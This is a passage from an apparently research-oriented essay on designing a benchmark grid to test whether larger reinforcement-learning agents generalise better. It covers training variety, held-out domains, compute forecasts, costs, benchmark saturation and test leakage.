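Suppose the suite has ten domains, each with a program that can generate many environments. Researchers make four training sets, with 4, 16, 64 and 256 environments per domain. Each set contains all the smaller ones, so comparisons between sets depend less on which environments the programs happen to generate. For a given model size and budget, an agent gets the same total amount of experience on every set. In a run of 100 million steps, it gets 2.5 million steps per environment with the smallest set and about 39,000 with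 the largest.

*CUA-Gym* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of data. It compares three training sets for models that operate computers: 10 environments with 300 recordings each, 80 with 38 each, and 80 with 75 each. The first two sets both have about 3,000 recordings, so a difference in results between them comes from variety. Models trained on the third set did better than those trained on the first, but the third set has both more variety and twice as many recordings, so that comparison can't separate the two effects. Researchers can make both comparisons on the grid because agents train on each set with several budgets.

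Variety is easy to overcount. In Banyan, every shallow task is also part of a deeper one, so Seth and colleagues count only the deepest tasks. They count a set of 256 recipe trees as 256 tasks, although it contains 1,536.

The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) took a robot policy learned from demonstrations and trained it further on growing numbers of simulated tasks. Transfer to unseen tasks improved with the number of training tasks, and it was especially important that those tasks required different strategies. A robot may therefore learn less from two hundred kitchens where it always lifts a cup from above than from twenty that require different grasps.

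The benefit also depended on the learning method. One method copied the policy's own successful attempts, and two others used a learned critic, either to choose among proposed actions or to update the policy. The methods with a critic improved much more on unseen tasks. If an agent doesn't benefit from variety, researchers should try a second algorithm on part of the grid before concluding that scale doesn't help.

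### Held-out domains, combinations and shifts

To test transfer, researchers leave each domain out of training in turn and then measure how quickly the agent learns tasks from it. Leaving out groups of related domains instead requires fewer training runs. The 200 training tasks in MMBench, for example, divide roughly into 91 tasks with robot arms, 55 with other simulated bodies and 54 games. Researchers would first have to move some tasks between groups, because some of the collections overlap.

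Three broad groups give only three estimates of transfer. If these vary as much as estimates from ten domains would, the 95% confidence interval for their average is about 3.5 times as wide as with ten. The real difference would be smaller, because ten domains are likely to overlap more than three broad groups do.

The composition test can use the same four training sets. If each domain has 1,024 possible combinations of parts, the sets cover about 0.4%, 1.6%, 6% and 25% of them. Researchers can test every agent on combinations outside the largest set to see how much coverage agents need to handle new combinations. The smallest set should include every part.

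The benchmark *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) has a similar split. It is a three-dimensional survival game with 16 basic tasks, such as climbing or opening a door, and four that require several of these skills in a row. All 20 tasks share physics, controls and reward, so an agent can't fail a combined task because of an unfamiliar interface. Agents trained only on the basic tasks did at least as well on the combined ones as agents trained on all 20.

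That result is weak evidence of composition because the scores were so low. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the average person scores 1, the best algorithm trained on the basic tasks averaged 0.25 on those tasks and 0.03 on the combined ones. With ten times as much training, it reached only 0.27 and 0.04. A scaling study needs some combined tasks that its smallest models can occasionally solve, or there will be no trend to fit.

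For the robustness test, researchers change the conditions in measured steps after training. They might rotate a camera by 5, 10, 20 and 40 degrees, or reduce friction by a tenth at a time. They should also test some of the changes in pairs.

### A compute ladder and recorded predictions

The grid has five model sizes and five computing budgets. If each budget is about 3.2 times the one before, the largest is 100 times the smallest. Researchers fit trends to the results from the four smaller budgets and publish predictions for the fifth before starting the largest runs. The predictions should cover both the training tasks and the held-out tests, and each prediction should have a margin of error.

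The precision of a forecast depends on the ladder. Let x be the logarithm of the budget to base 10, and suppose the measured results scatter around a straight line with standard deviation σ. The forecast of the line at x then has variance

σ²[1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where the xᵢ are the n budgets used in the fit and x̄ is their average. With the four smaller budgets, the standard error at the fifth is 1.2σ. With all five, it is 1.3σ at ten times the largest budget and 1.9σ at a hundred times. A wider ladder increases the sum in the denominator and makes the forecast more precise.

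The formula assumes that the trend stays straight. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that a forecast becomes less certain if researchers also have to estimate the level at which the curve flattens, and that a change in the training data can alter the curve. The paper recommends testing the fit on held-out runs and looking for patterns in the errors.

Forecasts can be very accurate when the data stay fixed. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle-physics data, using 136 combinations of model size and budget. It predicted the loss (prediction error) of five larger models to within 1%, at up to 113 times the largest budget in the fit. But an agent's data change as it learns. Zheng and colleagues could extrapolate Elo ratings but not mean returns. Researchers should therefore choose the measure for each held-out test carefully and give its forecast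 a wide margin of error.

Each part of the design tests the claim that scale generalises, meaning that larger models and budgets also make agents better outside the conditions they trained in:

| Part | Curve | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Growing training sets | Success in new environments from the training domains, against compute, for each training set | Larger runs improve only in the environments they trained in |
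| Held-out domains | Lead over the best agent trained from scratch, against compute | The lead stays flat or shrinks |
| Held-out combinations | Share of combinations an agent must practise to solve 70% of the others, against model size | The share stays the same |
| Graded shifts | Failure rate at each size of shift, against compute | Failures under shift stop falling while failures in training conditions keep falling |
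| Recorded predictions | Measured result minus forecast, for each test | Training results match the forecast and held-out results fall short of it |

A flat curve is evidence against the claim only if the study could have detected a rise. Researchers should decide in advance on the smallest improvement that matters, such as 5 percentage points, and run enough seeds to detect it. If scale improves composition but not transfer to new domains, the general claim is false, but the narrower claim that scale improves composition is true.

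### What it would cost

Training every combination of five model sizes, five budgets, four levels of variety and five seeds takes 500 runs. Repeating these runs with each of ten domains left out in turn adds 5,000 runs, while leaving out each of three groups of domains in turn adds 1,500. Both designs use the original 500 runs, with no domain left out, for comparison.

The small budgets add little to the cost. On this ladder, one run at each of the five budgets costs 1.46 times as much as a run at the largest budget alone. The table assumes that a run at the largest budget takes as long as the 100-million-step run by Hansen and colleagues, which took 4.6 days on a machine with two graphics cards, and that smaller runs take proportionally less time:

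| Design | Training runs | Equivalent runs at the largest budget | Days on 50 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No domain left out | 500 | 146 | 13 |
| Three groups left out in turn | 1,500 | 437 | 40 |
| Ten domains left out in turn | 5,000 | 1,458 | 134 |

These figures are rough because a budget measured in operations doesn't fix the running time. A model a tenth of the size takes ten times as many steps to use the same budget, so a slow simulator can make the smallest models the slowest to train.

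Researchers also have to tune the settings. Suppose they try every combination of five learning rates, five batch sizes and two model sizes at the three smallest budgets and all four levels of variety. That adds 600 runs, more than the main grid, but together they use only as much compute as 28 runs at the largest budget.

A reduced plan would probably be a better use of compute than the full 5,000 runs. Researchers could run the main grid first, find the best model size for each budget, and then leave out domains only for those sizes with the largest training set. Ten domains, five budgets and five seeds make 250 extra runs, which use about half as much compute as the main grid. However, the best size for the training tasks may not be the best for transfer, so researchers should also test one or two other sizes at one budget.

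Shift tests apply changes to finished agents, so they require no extra training unless researchers also train reference agents in the changed conditions. Adding a camera angle adds only test episodes, whereas another level of training variety would add 125 runs to the main grid. Testing four kinds of shift at five levels on 50 tasks, with 20 episodes per combination, takes 20,000 episodes per agent. At 500 steps per episode, that is 10 million steps, a tenth of the experience in a large training run, and the agent makes no learning updates.

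Transfer tests involve some training. If each agent trains on 20 held-out tasks for 100,000 steps per task, that adds 2 million steps per agent. For 1,500 agents, the total is 3 billion steps, as many as in 30 of the largest runs.

### What fast simulators change

Some newer simulators run on the same graphics processor as the agent, which lets the agent practise in thousands of copies of an environment at once. Farr (2026), in *Abstractions for Scaling Reinforcement Learning in JAX*, cites a billion Craftax steps in under an hour on one processor. Hansen and colleagues' agent took about 0.9 million steps an hour on two. Much of that difference arises because their agent plans before each action, but at Craftax speeds a university group could run a grid of 500 runs.

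It is usually better to give each run its own processor than to split one run across several, because splitting either loses much of the extra speed or makes the batch larger. When Farr spread a Craftax-Classic run over eight processors and kept the total batch the same, training was only 3.7 times as fast. When each processor had as many environments as the original run on one processor, the agent collected 7.1 times as many steps per second, but the total batch grew eightfold, which can change how well the agent learns.

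Speed also affects which environments researchers choose. Grid worlds and simple physics are easy to run in thousands of copies, while detailed camera images and soft objects are much harder. A suite made only of the fastest simulators could have millions of tasks and still leave out much of what a household robot must handle.

### What existing suites can support

The table shows which tests each suite supports as released, or with small changes:

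| Suite | Growing training sets | Held-out domains | Held-out combinations | Graded shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | No, fixed tasks | No, one domain | No | Yes, if researchers vary the physics |
| Procgen | Yes, new levels | Whole games, but in one domain | No | No, one seed changes many things |
| Craftax | Yes, new worlds | No, one game | Partly, through chains of achievements | Not built in |
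| Kinetix | Yes, new scenes | No, one domain | Partly, as random scenes reuse parts | Not built in |
| MMBench | Up to 200 tasks | Yes, ten collections | No | Not built in |
| OGBench | No, mostly fixed datasets | No | Yes, through stitching | No |
| Banyan | Yes, in three separate ways | No, one domain | Yes | Partly, through recipe depth |

MMBench is the only one of these suites with enough domains for the transfer test, but its smallest collections have just six tasks. Banyan has the best controls for composition, but only in a grid world. A practical first version could combine Banyan, Craftax, Kinetix and a Control Suite with variable physics under one interface. Mixing button presses and continuous actions should be workable, since MMBench already includes a version of Atari with continuous actions. This first version would have only four domains, two of them grid worlds, so most of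 the ten domains in the full design would need new environments.

### Saturation

As agents improve, a suite can become obsolete while researchers are still using it. Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, measured how quickly this happens in robot manipulation. They combined 395,092 trials by 44 policies on four benchmarks and placed policies and tasks on one Elo scale. A policy has an expected score of 50% on a task with the same rating. They call a benchmark saturated when the best policy has an expected score of at least 50% on 90% of the tasks.

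By this definition, benchmarks that were hard at release saturated 7 to 21 months later. Both extremes come from SimplerEnv, whose tasks for one robot lasted 7 months and for another 21. The ordinary version of RoboTwin 2.0 was saturated at release. Only RoboDojo, released in July 2026, hasn't saturated, and Yang and colleagues expect it to do so around September 2027. It may saturate sooner, because their forecast leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65% on RoboDojo in November 2026. The best policy in their fit scored 42%.

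That definition of saturation is fairly loose. The randomised version of RoboTwin 2.0 counts as saturated although the best average score on it is 76%, which leaves room to distinguish better policies. A scaling study instead needs its largest run to score below the ceiling and its smallest above the floor. A benchmark that the best models have saturated can still work for a range of small models, but it can't show whether the trend continues up to the best ones.

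A suite for scaling studies needs a wide range of difficulty that researchers can extend by changing a setting. Randomising the scene made the task harder in all 69 pairs that Yang and colleagues compared. On RoboTwin 2.0, it typically cut a 50% chance of success to 8%. Hard tasks take longer to test, because small models rarely succeed and researchers need many attempts to measure a low success rate. Someone also has to check that the tasks are possible. Albrecht and colleagues had 32 people spend about 215 hours in total playing all 1,000 of Avalon's test worlds, and found one that was impossible.

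Researchers should also save their trained agents. When a harder version of the suite comes out, they can place both versions on one scale by running the old agents on the new version, though this takes some testing. In Yang and colleagues' data, such a scale predicted a policy's average score on a benchmark it hadn't been fitted to with an error of 6.8 points, compared with 11.9 when the other policies' average was used as the prediction.

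### Leakage

A held-out test stops measuring generalisation if the test environments, or close copies of them, get into the training data. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, showed how large the effect can be on SimplerEnv, which doesn't restrict training data. X-VLA, a model with 0.9 billion parameters and broad pretraining, had succeeded in 92 of 96 attempts. The researchers trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task, without robot pretraining, on scripted demonstrations recorded in almost the same conditions as the test. Together these small policies succeeded in 91 of 96 attempts. A high score on SimplerEnv therefore doesn't show whether a model generalises or was trained in conditions close to those of the test.

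A fixed list of tasks can cause a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues built a model that couldn't read instructions and looked up each task by its number. It succeeded in 99% to 100% of attempts on three of LIBERO's four task groups.

New random seeds only partly solve the problem. When Jiang and colleagues redrew LIBERO's starting positions with the original generator, the success rates of three policies changed by less than one percentage point. But in CALVIN, where a robot attempts five tasks in a row, the blocks can start anywhere within a range during training and always start in the same places during the test. When the researchers moved the blocks to other positions from the training range, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. A fresh test set should therefore vary everything that varied in training.

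The suite's rules should list the permitted training data, and its organisers should generate the final test environments after researchers have submitted their agents. The organisers then have to run every agent themselves, which Gym's designers wanted to avoid. Pretrained models are harder to test fairly because people outside the developer may not know what they were trained on. For these models, the safest test is a domain built after training ended. It is also the most expensive, because the domain has to be replaced once its details are public.

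### Narrow generators

Any program that generates environments risks producing a large number that differ only in minor ways. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models to use software tools in 50, 75 and 85 generated environments. Going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85, possibly because the later environments overlapped with earlier ones. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, since the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10.

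To detect whether an agent is learning the quirks of one generator, researchers can test it on new environments from that generator and from one that another team wrote for the same domain. If results improve on the first set but not on the second, the agent is learning those quirks. The test needs no extra training runs, but somebody has to write and maintain a second generator for each domain. An alternative that takes less work is to keep one feature of the original generator, such as hinged doors, out of all the training sets and use it only in testing.

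### Averages that hide failing domains

When Hansen and colleagues gave their agent camera images in addition to its usual observations, its average score on MMBench rose by only 0.004. But its score rose by 0.125 in RoboDesk, a set of desk tasks for a robot arm, and fell by 0.029 in the Control Suite. The overall average depends on how many tasks each collection contains. Meta-World has 49 of the 200 tasks and RoboDesk has 6, so the same improvement across a collection raises the overall average about eight times as much in Meta-World as in RoboDesk.

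Researchers should report every domain separately, give domains equal weight in any average and state the worst result. These figures are less precise than a plain average over all tasks. If all tasks are equally noisy, the standard error for a domain with 6 tasks is almost six times that for an average over 200 tasks, and matching the smaller error would take about 33 times as many runs of each task. Adding tasks to the small domains would help more than running extra seeds on the existing ones.

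They should also publish the result of every test episode, which takes almost no extra work. Most robotics papers give only an average. Jiang and colleagues found that on LIBERO, the published averages were enough to prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of claimed improvements over the previous best. Many of the others may be real, but readers can't tell without the individual results.

### An earlier proposal

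After DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a three-dimensional world with generated maps and games, Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner suggested a related study in *Proposal*. They argued that a law relating performance to compute isn't enough to predict what agents will do outside XLand, because the real world is more complex. The study's main curve would show how much compute an agent needs to generalise well at each level of complexity.

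Meulemans and colleagues proposed to vary the size of the world, the range of goals, the available actions and the number of other players. Counting the possible policies shows why these might matter differently. An agent that has to choose one of A actions for every combination of S states and G goals has A^(S × G) possible policies. With 4 actions, 100 states and 10 goals, that is 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰⁰. Doubling the number of goals gives 2⁴⁰⁰⁰, while doubling the number of actions gives only 2³⁰⁰⁰. They say this count probably exaggerates the difficulty, because real agents treat similar situations alike.

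In their proposal, a wide range of tasks is something an agent has to master, while in the grid it is something that helps the agent with new tasks. The Banyan experiments suggest that both are true. Researchers can measure both effects in the same runs if they also record how much compute an agent needs to master each of the four training sets.

Meulemans and colleagues also prefer a threshold to an average. They would call an agent's generalisation sufficient only if it passed a set score on almost every test task, so that high scores on some tasks couldn't hide failures on others. However, a threshold can make steady progress look sudden. An agent that improves from 0.40 to 0.49 on every task still passes none at a threshold of 0.50, and a little more training could make it pass them all. The average over the lowest-scoring tasks, which they suggest as an alternative, changes more smoothly.

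A commenter on the proposal asked for the exchange rate between the variety of problems and the number of samples, which the grid can provide. Suppose an agent trained on 16 environments per domain needs 3.2 times the compute to match one trained on 64. In that part of the grid, four times the variety has the same effect as about three times the compute. The rate would probably change along the ladder, because extra variety is less useful to agents that have had little practice in each environment.

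Meulemans and colleagues doubted whether clean laws of this kind exist, or whether one formula could cover all the kinds of complexity. They suggested starting in simple two-dimensional worlds, partly because DeepMind hadn't released XLand. Fast simulators now make the two-dimensional version practical, but they don't address the group's other concern that real applications may not behave like more complex versions of XLand.

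### The objection that only deployment counts

A stronger objection is that designers have to choose a suite's domains, parts and shifts in advance, whereas an open world includes things that nobody thought of. On this view, only real use can show whether an agent copes with an open world.

The objection is right that even a perfect score on held-out tests can't show how an agent will handle situations the designers didn't imagine. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge this limit in Avalon. A bad score is more conclusive. If larger models don't transfer between simulated domains, or fail when a camera moves by ten degrees, there is little reason to expect scale alone to make them reliable in unfamiliar homes.

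Deployment also provides limited evidence. A robot that works well in 50 homes has been tested under 50 sets of uncontrolled conditions, so when it fails, the cause is hard to isolate. Researchers can't put 500 agents through identical conditions in people's homes, so they couldn't fit the scaling curves there. Results also may not carry over between robots. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation at more than a hundred sites, in which policy rankings agreed only weakly between types of robot.

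Real-world tests are better used to check the suite. Researchers could pick ten agents from different parts of the grid and compare how they rank in the suite with how they rank on physical robots. Testing each agent on 20 tasks, with 20 attempts per task, would take 4,000 attempts, or about 133 hours of robot time at two minutes per attempt. If the rankings disagreed, the suite would be measuring the wrong things, even if its curves were regular. Pumacay and colleagues found moderate agreement between simulated and real results when they changed one condition at a time, but they didn't test whether this agreement holds across model sizes.

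Jiang and colleagues consider a similar test impractical for published robot policies, because researchers have no agreed set of real tasks and retraining every policy on the same data would cost too much. The agents in a scaling study already share their training data, so they don't need this retraining. There is still no agreed set of real tasks, although *ManipulationNet* (2026) is building shared real-world benchmarks for robot manipulation, and some earlier projects gave research teams remote access to identical robots.
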